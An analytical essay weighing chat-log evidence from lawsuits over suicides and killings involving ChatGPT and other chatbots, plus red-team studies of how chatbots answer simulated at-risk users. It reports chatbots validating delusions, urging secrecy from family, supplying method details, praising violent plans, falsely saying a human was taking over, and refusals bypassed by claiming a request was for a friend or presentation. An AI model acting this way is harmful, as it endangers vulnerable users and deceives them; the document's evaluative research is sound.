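OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* describes a *Washington Post* analysis of account data from the family's lawyers, which counted 74 warnings against suicide. The figures could both be correct, because OpenAI's includes advice to contact "trusted individuals", whereas the *Post* may have counted only explicit warnings. Neither total shows when ChatGPT gave these responses, or whether it then answered the question that had prompted them.

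Edelson PC relies on a different count, in which Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a teenager's questions, and a message that recommends a suicide hotline also contains the word "suicide". A chatbot that only referred him to help could therefore also have used the word far more often than he did.

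Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The photograph Adam sent on his last night scored 0% for self-harm. The firm says the systems recorded these scores at the time. If lawyers instead obtained them by running the chats through OpenAI's public moderation tool after his death, the scores would show only what the company could have detected. OpenAI's internal records would show what its systems detected at the time.

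Edelson PC also blames a change in OpenAI's rules. It alleges that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care" with them. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The timing fits the allegation, but it fits equally well if Adam's growing distress led him to use the chatbot more. Comparing many users before and after that date would help separate the two explanations, but only OpenAI has the data.

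### Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Alice Carrier

Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died in July 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework help as a college student in Texas, according to court documents cited by PolitiFact. His parents allege that he came to treat it as a close friend while he withdrew from them. His last conversation lasted more than four hours, and he repeatedly made clear during it that he meant to die. His parents say ChatGPT mostly replied as an admiring friend and gave him a crisis line number only near the end. It also told him that a human was taking over the conversation, although it could not arrange that.

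A log like this is unusually informative because his intention was explicit for hours and every reply is timestamped. It can show that help came late. He ignored the number at the end of the night, but he may have been much harder to reach by then, so we can't infer that he would have ignored it at the start.

Joshua Enneking, 26, died in August 2025. He too had begun with ordinary tasks and later confided in ChatGPT about his depression. His mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that it gave him practical information about suicide. She also alleges that he asked what would lead OpenAI to alert the police, and that ChatGPT told him such alerts were rare and usually limited to imminent, specific plans. On the day he died he described such a plan, and nobody came, though his mother believes he was hoping somebody would.

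OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If Enneking's mother has quoted ChatGPT's reply accurately, it described a safeguard that did not exist for someone in his position. The log can show what ChatGPT told him and what he wrote afterwards, but his hope of rescue is only a reasonable inference from those messages.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it was reviewing the filings in these suits and others filed the same month. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward real-world support.

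Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died in 2025 at 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026). Alice had used ChatGPT since 2023 to fix computers and game consoles, and in 2024 she began asking it about her suicidal thoughts. At first it told her to contact a crisis line or the emergency services. Her mother alleges that after OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, it criticised Alice's partner and told her that "maybe this is just the end".

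Her case allows a rough comparison between two versions of ChatGPT, because she raised the same subject before and after the updates. But her illness may also have changed, and if her later messages were more desperate, the old version might have answered them differently too. Researchers could test this by giving her later messages to the earlier model, if OpenAI still has it. The company called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used is no longer available.

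### Mathias Habib

The most recent of these cases is that of Mathias Habib, 15. His family sued in October 2026, and their suit is one of 33 in the California proceeding, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The organisation says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

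This claim is stronger than the one in Raine's case, since it makes ChatGPT the source of the wish to die rather than something that fed it. The evidence published so far is also thinner. Tech Justice Law's announcement quotes none of the chats. The father in this case speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, while a lawyer for the family speaks of months of conversations, and these could mean very different amounts of exposure. The log could show who first raised the idea that death was freedom, but not what else his son was reading or what he had kept from his family.

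OpenAI usually answers that it trains its models to direct people to help when they express an intention to harm themselves, but this may not address the allegation. A boy who discusses whether life is worth its suffering might never state that intention, so he might never be referred to help. But many teenagers ask such questions without being in danger, and a chatbot that treated each of them as an emergency would be useless for discussing philosophy.

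### Practical help, approval, isolation and referral

Practical help is the easiest conduct to verify for a chatbot. Adam Raine asked ChatGPT about methods on 21 March and reported an attempt before dawn the next day. Edelson PC also alleges that he died in the way ChatGPT had discussed with him. The acts followed the replies quickly and matched them closely, which is good evidence that he used the information. But he had told ChatGPT on 10 March that he had already made similar preparations many times, so the idea wasn't new to him. OpenAI also claims that he found information elsewhere, which his browsing history and his account with the other AI service could confirm or refute.

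Approval is harder to judge because it depends on tone and context. In April, ChatGPT praised Adam's plan as if it were fiction and called his choice of date "symbolic". A month earlier, it had told him to listen to the part of himself that hesitated. Someone who read only one of these replies would misjudge the record as a whole. Adam's next messages may show whether the praise influenced him, for example if he stopped wavering after reading it.

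Several families allege that ChatGPT discouraged contact with other people. Shamblin's parents say that when he avoided calling his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him that the date did not oblige him to call. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, and that it was "honestly wise" for now not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to, then wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This may be the most damaging exchange in the case, because Adam was proposing a way to be rescued and ChatGPT argued against it.

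OpenAI's point that people ignored Adam's cries for help may rest partly on the same conversations. In late March he told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that it had seen his pain, but that the one person who should be paying attention had not. ChatGPT had only his account, and his mother may not have noticed the mark. So the log is good evidence of what Adam believed about his family, but not of how they behaved.

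A log also cannot show what a person would have told others without a chatbot. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before she died, told WKBW that her family cannot know whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person. Friends could provide some evidence if the person had confided similar things to them, or if they noticed when the person stopped doing so.

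Late or missing crisis referrals are easier to date than to interpret. Edelson PC concedes that ChatGPT answered Adam's most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to seek help, but complains that the conversation then continued. Alice Carrier also received referrals, but when she said that crisis lines didn't help her, ChatGPT agreed. One would expect this from a sycophantic model, which may drop its own good advice as soon as the user rejects it. A simple tally would count such an exchange as a referral, even though the chatbot had taken it back.

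On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its safeguards might not work during longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The people in these cases tended to have very long conversations, so a safeguard that worked well for most users could still have failed them.

People also disagree about what a chatbot should do after the referral. Kristie Carrier wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. Edelson PC objects that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule of refusing such requests with an instruction to give users a space to "feel heard and understood". Refusal would have kept the practical information from Adam, but it would also have left him alone at four in the morning after an attempt that, by his own account, nobody else knew about. A chatbot could withhold the information and keep talking. A log can show whether it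 did so, but not which approach would have kept a particular person alive.

Carrier also says that OpenAI's systems never flagged her daughter's conversations for human review, although Alice had mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. A user's copy of a chat does not record flags or reviews, so only OpenAI's records could prove this.

### Selective excerpts

OpenAI said that the Raines' original complaint quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. The amended complaint, filed a month before OpenAI said this, also has examples of selective quotation. In one exchange, the Raines' law firm, Edelson PC, replaced an entire reply, in which ChatGPT resisted and offered crisis resources, with a five-word summary in brackets. The complaint's opening pages quote ChatGPT's answer to Adam's last practical question as a complete sentence, but a longer quotation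 near the end of the narrative shows that the sentence continued with a qualification. Several of the worst passages contain ellipses, including the one in which ChatGPT asked him not to leave anything in view. The complaint also dates one conversation to five days before his death in one place and to one day before his death in another.

These defects are real, but they don't much change what the quoted exchanges show. In the fuller version of its last practical answer, ChatGPT still answers the question, and it is hard to think of missing words that would make its reply about being found a good one. Omissions matter more for judging the case as a whole. Adam's father spent hours reading the chats and found his son discussing politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, according to the Oman Observer. A reader of the complaint sees a few dozen exchanges out of many thousands, so they can't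 tell how ChatGPT usually responded when Adam was in distress.

OpenAI was also selective, publishing its count of referrals but submitting the transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders could not check whether a referral came before, during or after harmful advice. It said it sealed the transcripts to limit the exposure of sensitive material. In a December 2025 update, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision about what to make public. The Raines later opposed coordinating their suit with the others, while OpenAI supported it. A judge approved the coordination in February 2026 and paused the cases until a new judge took charge.

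An independent reviewer could improve on both sides' evidence by collecting every message in which Adam mentioned suicide, along with the reply that followed, and having several clinicians grade the replies without knowing what happened to him. The grades would show what share of the replies were good or bad, rather than just listing the worst or counting the best. They would also show whether the replies got worse as the conversations grew longer.

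Even complete logs from all these cases would be an unrepresentative sample of the people who talk to chatbots about suicide. Edelson PC says that ChatGPT's role in Adam's death would have stayed hidden if his parents had not searched his devices. Reiley learned of Sophie's chats only months after her death. Other families may be locked out of a phone, never think to look, or find the chats deleted, so there could be many similar deaths that nobody has connected to a chatbot.

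The same process also overrepresents bad replies. A family that opens the account and finds patient advice and repeated referrals has little reason to sue, and there is no suicide case when a chatbot talks someone out of it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, WKBW reported. The lawsuits involve a few dozen of these people at most.

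## What do the chat records show in the violence cases?

After a killing, police usually seize the attacker's devices, and prosecutors have their own reasons to read the chats, so less depends on what a family's lawyers choose to quote. In the Florida State University shooting case, prosecutors gave reporters more than 13,000 messages, a much fuller record than the public has for any of the suicides. For most of the other violence cases, the public has only a few quoted lines or none, and an accused killer may benefit from blaming a chatbot. All the attackers whose ages are known were adults at the time, though the youngest was only 18.

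### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee killed Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a manager at a catering company, and wounded five or six others, depending on the account. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, and are seeking the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. His trial will not begin until June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

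A *Florida Phoenix* review of the messages, published in Orlando Weekly, found that Ikner consulted ChatGPT almost daily about homework, clothes, his weight and women. From March 2024, he also repeatedly told it about suicidal thoughts. He asked about far-right ideas and, nearly a year before the shooting, whether Timothy McVeigh, the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, might have been right. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that Ikner and ChatGPT discussed several earlier school shootings the month before the attack. She says ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist about his depression but referred him to a suicide hotline only twice, despite his many questions about suicide.

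The night before the shooting, Ikner told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. At one point he asked what the point of life was when everybody saw him as a bug. ChatGPT tried to console him, and he then asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). ChatGPT answered as if this were an ordinary news question. That morning he also asked about media coverage, the student union and his guns, and ChatGPT answered. It asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?", but only to recommend a firearm or ammunition.

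His last question came three minutes before the shooting and was about a shotgun, according to the *Phoenix*. That exchange may have contributed the least of any in the log, even though it looks the most damaging. Joshi says the shotgun failed to fire and he then used a handgun. ChatGPT's explanation of the handgun is more relevant to the deaths, but accounts of its timing differ. The Florida Attorney General's Office says it came minutes before the attack, while the *Phoenix* places it somewhere in the two hours before the shooting.

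Joshi accuses ChatGPT of encouraging Ikner's delusions and helping to convince him that political change can require violence. The replies she quotes at length are about news coverage, crowds on campus and the public's reaction to a shooting, and none argues for violence. She also says it flattered him and supported him when he said, a few days before the attack, that he was struggling with his mental health, but being kind to someone in distress is not encouraging him to kill. If ChatGPT did endorse political violence, the 13,000 messages should include a reply that does so.

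Ikner had other influences. The guns belonged to his stepmother, and he told ChatGPT that he had been bullied, was lonely and kept being rejected by women. He was also interested in Hitler and fascism. The log begins in March 2024, so readers cannot tell from it which of these interests he already had when he started using ChatGPT.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers and did not encourage anything illegal. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes the company calling ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people". After learning of the attack, OpenAI identified an account it believed was Ikner's and told the police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has since argued in court that it could not have known what he was planning. Joshi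 replies that the conversations taken together would have alerted any thinking person.

The log gives some support to both. Ikner told ChatGPT he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl, and it said dating her would be illegal. Months later it helped him write to her as his girlfriend, apparently without connecting the two conversations. So it may well have failed to connect a remark about McVeigh with a question about guns many months later. But on the morning of the shooting, he asked about an attack on his own campus, the number of victims and how to use his guns, all within a few hours, so ChatGPT didn't need a long memory to connect those questions.

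### Was the information available elsewhere?

OpenAI has a strong argument that Ikner could have found the facts themselves elsewhere. Manuals and videos explain how common guns work, and a student can learn when his own student union is busy by walking past it. Without ChatGPT, he would probably have needed only a few more minutes to find the same information. Delay can matter when someone is wavering, but according to Joshi, Ikner spent almost an hour in a campus car park before the attack, so a slightly slower search may not have changed much.

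The argument that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere is weaker if the alternative is a safer chatbot. A shop assistant who heard the same questions in the same order might have refused to answer or called someone, even though every answer was in a library. ChatGPT could have stopped answering, asked Ikner what was wrong or alerted a human reviewer. He might then have turned to a search engine, but the availability of the facts does not show what a reviewer or the police could have done with two hours' notice.

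The comparison with search results also doesn't answer the charge of encouragement, because search results don't praise a user's plan. OpenAI denies that charge separately, and the chatbot's published replies in Ikner's case mostly support the denial.

A factual answer can still encourage someone if he learns from it that his plan will work. Joshi alleges that Ikner wanted national attention. When Ikner asked about a shooting at Florida State with several victims, ChatGPT told him that it would almost certainly receive national coverage. Any journalist could have said the same, but the answer could encourage someone planning an attack for fame. If Joshi is right about Ikner's motive, this reply is better evidence of encouragement than ChatGPT's compliments or its help with his homework.

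### The University of South Florida killings and other requests for information

Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, graduate students at the University of South Florida, died in 2026. Florida alleges that Hisham Abugharbieh used ChatGPT to plot their killing and that it advised him on how to dispose of bodies, how to disguise a car's identity and whether cars were checked at the crime scene.

All of these subjects have more to do with hiding a killing than with committing one. If Abugharbieh asked about them afterwards, the answers cannot have caused the deaths, although they may have hindered the investigation. If he asked beforehand, they might have made him more confident of escaping punishment. Florida's complaint gives no dates for the questions and quotes none of the replies, so it doesn't establish when he asked. It also contains nothing about his motives or state of mind. OpenAI's general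 position is zero tolerance for the use of its tools in violence.

Timing also matters in the case of Darron Lee, a former American football player accused of killing his girlfriend. The Florida Attorney General's Office says he asked ChatGPT whether a fall could explain puncture wounds. ChatGPT answered and offered to check whether the details fitted that explanation, which a search engine would not have done. The exchange is evidence that ChatGPT helped with a cover story, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with a killing.

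Florida also cites Matthew Livelsberger, who asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. Livelsberger was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed a chatbot's help less than most people would.

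### Stein-Erik Soelberg and other delusions

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had come to believe she was spying on him and trying to kill him. In the replies quoted by the Florida Attorney General's Office, ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy to suspect her of poisoning him, and that a receipt for Chinese food contained symbols for her and a demon. When Adams was annoyed that he had switched off a printer, it said her reaction fit someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

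The printer reply is especially damaging because it treated an ordinary family quarrel as evidence against the person he later killed. People who believe that spies are following them can also find this kind of agreement online, from others who believe the same. But those people may get bored or disagree, and few would be available to interpret every new incident at home.

The complaint from Soelberg's estate says he had also divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol, The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The complaint says ChatGPT expanded a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", but also that the killings would not have happened without his relationship with it. Both claims could be true, but the first makes the second harder to prove, because a man so ready to believe might have reached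 the same conclusion about his mother without ChatGPT. His medical history and earliest chats could show whether he already suspected her.

The estate of Soelberg's mother is suing separately. Richard Seeborg, the federal judge who let both suits continue in April 2026, said that what caused her death and what caused his suicide are not necessarily the same question. The reply about the printer is relevant mainly to her death. When Soelberg imagined being with ChatGPT in the afterlife, it answered, "With you to the last breath and beyond", which is more relevant to his suicide. OpenAI has called such cases heartbreaking. It had argued that the federal suit should be dismissed or paused because of the one in state court, a procedural argument that does not address what ChatGPT told Soelberg.

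According to Law360, the North Carolina suit of November 2026 accuses ChatGPT of feeding a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then of writing a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If the chat log contains such a plan, OpenAI could hardly argue that she might have found it on the internet, although she might have found the individual pieces of information in it there.

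The allegation about delusions is harder to judge. A chatbot has only the user's account of her marriage, and many women who say their husbands are abusive are right, so a chatbot that doubted all of them would do a great deal of harm. But ChatGPT could accept this user's account and still refuse to help kill her husband. The plan is therefore stronger evidence against ChatGPT than its sympathetic replies, even if she was wrong about him.

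Florida's complaint also mentions Samuel Whittemore, a Maine man who killed his wife and attacked his mother. He had talked to ChatGPT for several hours a day and come to believe that robots were taking over the world. The complaint quotes none of those conversations, so it shows only that the heavy use and the delusion occurred together. He might have talked to ChatGPT so much because he was already ill.

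### Chat logs of delusional users

A few lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots respond in this way. The most detailed study so far, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team found these people through a support group, a survey and journalists. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

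The researchers drew up 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, and had another language model apply them. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 labelling decisions. The researchers also checked by hand every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Believing that a chatbot is sentient can make a user hostile to real people. Some users feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and the researchers thought this fear fed delusions about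 AI developers, including the belief that OpenAI was committing genocide.

The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. By comparison, they discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases involving suicidal thoughts. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company he blamed for killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

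Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of encouraging replies as 17%, not 33.3%. The lower figure is almost identical to the share that discouraged violence, so the researchers may have confused the two. Even 17% would be alarming, since the chatbots would have encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it. But 82 messages from a few unusual users are weak evidence of the rate among everyone else.

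Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as many messages after an expression of romantic interest as after other messages. Affectionate replies might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both talk longer and invite more affection. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations. They had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it is unclear whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones. All 19 people reported harm, but the study had no diagnoses or medical outcomes to help check how much of it came from the chatbot.

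Current chatbots still showed behaviour associated with delusions when *DelusionEval* (2026) tested them on 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The test is demanding because each chatbot takes over a conversation in which an older model may already have agreed with the delusion many times. It shows how a chatbot behaves once a spiral is under way, but not whether that chatbot would have started one.

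### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He surrendered without hurting anyone. Earlier that month he had created a chatbot companion named Sarai on Replika, and they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. Prosecutors said that when he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and that when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise.

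This is much plainer encouragement than anything published from Ikner's chats. It also came eleven months before ChatGPT existed, so the problem of chatbots approving of violent plans did not begin with OpenAI.

But Chail had a motive before he began talking to Sarai. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had already applied for police and military jobs, hoping to get close to the royal family. The encouragement could have strengthened his resolve or made him act sooner, but it did not give him the idea.

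In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital. The judge referred to psychiatric evidence that Chail was vulnerable to his AI girlfriend because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. He also found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. The judge's remarks are not a finding that Replika caused the break-in, because sentencing did not require him to decide whether it would have happened without the chatbot. Replika's maker, Luka, was not on trial and did not have to defend the chatbot's replies.

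### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five children aged 12 or 13 and a teacher at a school. Harrison Dupré reports eight victims dead and 27 wounded. Florida states in its complaint that nine people died, which may include the shooter.

Months earlier, Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT had contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. According to Futurism, OpenAI flagged them internally and considered telling the police. After a debate, its leaders decided not to and closed her account. She opened another one before the attack. She may still have been 17 when OpenAI flagged the first account, which would make her the only attacker described here who was a minor during any of the events.

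OpenAI said afterwards that her activity had not met its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Plaintiffs accuse the company of keeping silent and of assisting her, and either charge could be true without the other.

The charge that OpenAI stayed silent depends on what it knew and what a warning would have achieved. Whether she could have found information elsewhere doesn't matter here, because the company would have known about her messages even if ChatGPT had refused every request. The police already knew something about her. They said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. Another warning might have changed little, or it might have led them to remove any guns in the house again. Records of those visits would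 be at least as useful as the chats for judging which was more likely.

The charge that ChatGPT assisted Van Rootselaar depends on its replies, and the public knows very little about them. The published descriptions mostly cover what she wrote, and a user can describe a massacre to a chatbot that refuses to help with it. OpenAI's decision to close her first account suggests that the company thought she had broken its rules, not that ChatGPT had aided her. Her second account may be better evidence because she used it closer to the attack. If she planned the shooting there, closing the first account failed to stop her from getting help, but if she only asked about schoolwork, it would be difficult to argue that ChatGPT's later replies assisted her.

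False alarms give a company reason to be cautious about calling the police. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the language model labelled 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the human reviewers rejected 51 of those labels. The problem would be much bigger among ordinary users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users were planning an attack, and that a system flagged 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 of the 1,000 and about 1.2 million other people, so only about one in 1,200 of those flagged would be planning an attack.

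This is a good argument against automatically sending every flagged chat to the police. It is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did before Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had already picked out Van Rootselaar's account and debated whether to report it.

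## How do chatbots answer users who seem suicidal or violent?

Researchers use simulated-user tests to estimate how often chatbots reply badly to people in danger, which the lawsuits cannot show. In these tests, researchers pose as a user in danger and grade the chatbot's replies.

### How the tests work

Researchers invent a user, such as a depressed 13-year-old, and write the messages this user will send. Some tests use a single message, and others run for many turns, each made up of a message and its reply. Graders then apply a fixed rule to each reply, such as marking whether it contains information that could lead to an injury.

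Careful testers send the same message many times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it a minute later. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a message 5% of the time, a tester who sends it once will most likely see nothing wrong. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and over 99% in 100.

The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the chatbot does. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a particular message 5% of the time, graders who count replies will record a 5% failure rate, while graders who count messages that ever drew a dangerous reply will record that message as a failure.

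### Questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each chatbot each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies, and grouped the questions into five levels of risk based on clinicians' judgements, according to HealthDay (2025). They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly, which is desirable for a question about suicide statistics but dangerous for one about methods.

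Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported on a study in which chatbots handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well but were inconsistent on those in between. The Associated Press (2025) wrote that the chatbots generally avoided the riskiest questions, while 404 Media wrote that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time. These accounts can both be right, because the study classed the riskiest questions as "very high" risk, one level above "high."

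These were separate questions rather than conversations, so the study can't show what a chatbot would do after a user explained why he was asking.

### Ten bots and three troubled teenagers

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested whether chatbots would oppose a bad idea. Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as a depressed 15-year-old girl, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. In each role, Clark asked ten bots to support two unwise or dangerous plans. The bots included ChatGPT, Gemini, Replika, two Character.AI characters and several therapy apps. Clark praised the bots for being supportive, pressed them to take a position, and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

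The paper's text reports 19 endorsements out of a possible 60, or 32%, but both of its tables add up to 20. The discrepancy seems to come from the two companion chatbots, which together have seven endorsements in the text and eight in the table. This barely changes the total, and the bots differed from each other by much more. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one idea out of six, while the companion chatbot Nomi endorsed five.

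Florida uses this study in its complaint against OpenAI:

| Teenager's idea | Bots that endorsed it, in Clark's study | Florida's version |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month | 9 of 10 | "90% of the time" |
| Drop out of high school | 4 of 10 | "40% of the time" |
| Join her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 of 10 | "30% of the time" |
| Date an older teacher | 3 of 10 | "30% of the time" |
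| Take a knife to school | 1 of 10 | Not mentioned |
| Try cocaine | 0 of 10 | Not mentioned |

The complaint's percentages match Clark's, but the words "of the time" change what they mean. Clark found that three of the ten bots supported a teenager's wish to join her AI friends in eternity. A reader of the complaint could easily conclude that ChatGPT does so in three conversations out of ten. ChatGPT endorsed only one of the six ideas, so it supported at most one of the four that Florida lists, most likely the month in the bedroom.

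The Florida Attorney General's Office also omits Clark's doubt about whether those three bots recognized "eternity" as a reference to suicide. Missing a veiled reference to suicide is dangerous, but it isn't the same as approving of suicide. All ten bots responded clearly when the teenagers mentioned self-harm explicitly, so the study is better evidence that chatbots miss hints than that they encourage young people to kill themselves.

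### "Fake Friend"

Florida also relies on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The centre, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 messages for each and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours per account. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could get round this by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. ChatGPT gave the depressed girl's account suicide notes addressed to her family and friends 72 minutes after registration.

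The researchers then sent each of the same 60 messages to GPT-4o 20 times through an API, which lets programs use the model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. One researcher labelled the replies, a second checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements.

GPT-4o answered each message fairly consistently. Of the 60 messages, 24 drew no harmful replies in 20 attempts. All 638 harmful replies came from the other 36, which drew them 89% of the time on average. The overall rate of about half therefore depended heavily on which messages the researchers had chosen.

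The 53% also doesn't show how ChatGPT treated users it knew to be 13. The researchers gave that age when they registered the three accounts, but only one of the messages they sent through the API states it. Others mention school or parents. In the accounts, ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 45 of the 60 messages, compared with 36 through the API. The centre suspects that ChatGPT's built-in instructions make it more compliant. But the researchers also argued with refusals and took up ChatGPT's suggestions when using the accounts, which could explain the difference.

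The centre's findings come from only three conversations, all of which the researchers designed to see whether ChatGPT would produce detailed harmful plans. Florida describes the findings as what happened in "a typical conversation with ChatGPT", in which a brief warning came before such a plan. The conversations are good evidence that a 13-year-old could get this material from ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, but they don't show how often that happened.

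### Simulated attackers

The centre and CNN ran a similar test about violence in November and December 2025. They posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They expressed an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported 720 replies, an average of four from each chatbot per scenario.

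Perplexity assisted a would-be attacker in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. The researchers also counted how often chatbots tried to dissuade the user, since a chatbot can refuse without doing so. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies and was the only chatbot to do so reliably. Character.AI actively encouraged violence, according to the centre's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

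Gizmodo thought the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is a fair objection to a precise ranking. If the replies were evenly divided, each chatbot gave 72, and Perplexity and Meta AI differed by only about two replies. But chance could hardly explain why one chatbot always helped and another usually refused. The results suggest that by late 2025 a developer could build a chatbot that recognised this pattern of questions, but they don't show that OpenAI could have done so before the Florida State shooting that April.

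### Newer chatbots

The largest recent test is *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it sent the same messages again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

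ChatGPT did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026). That is an improvement if it holds up in other tests. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

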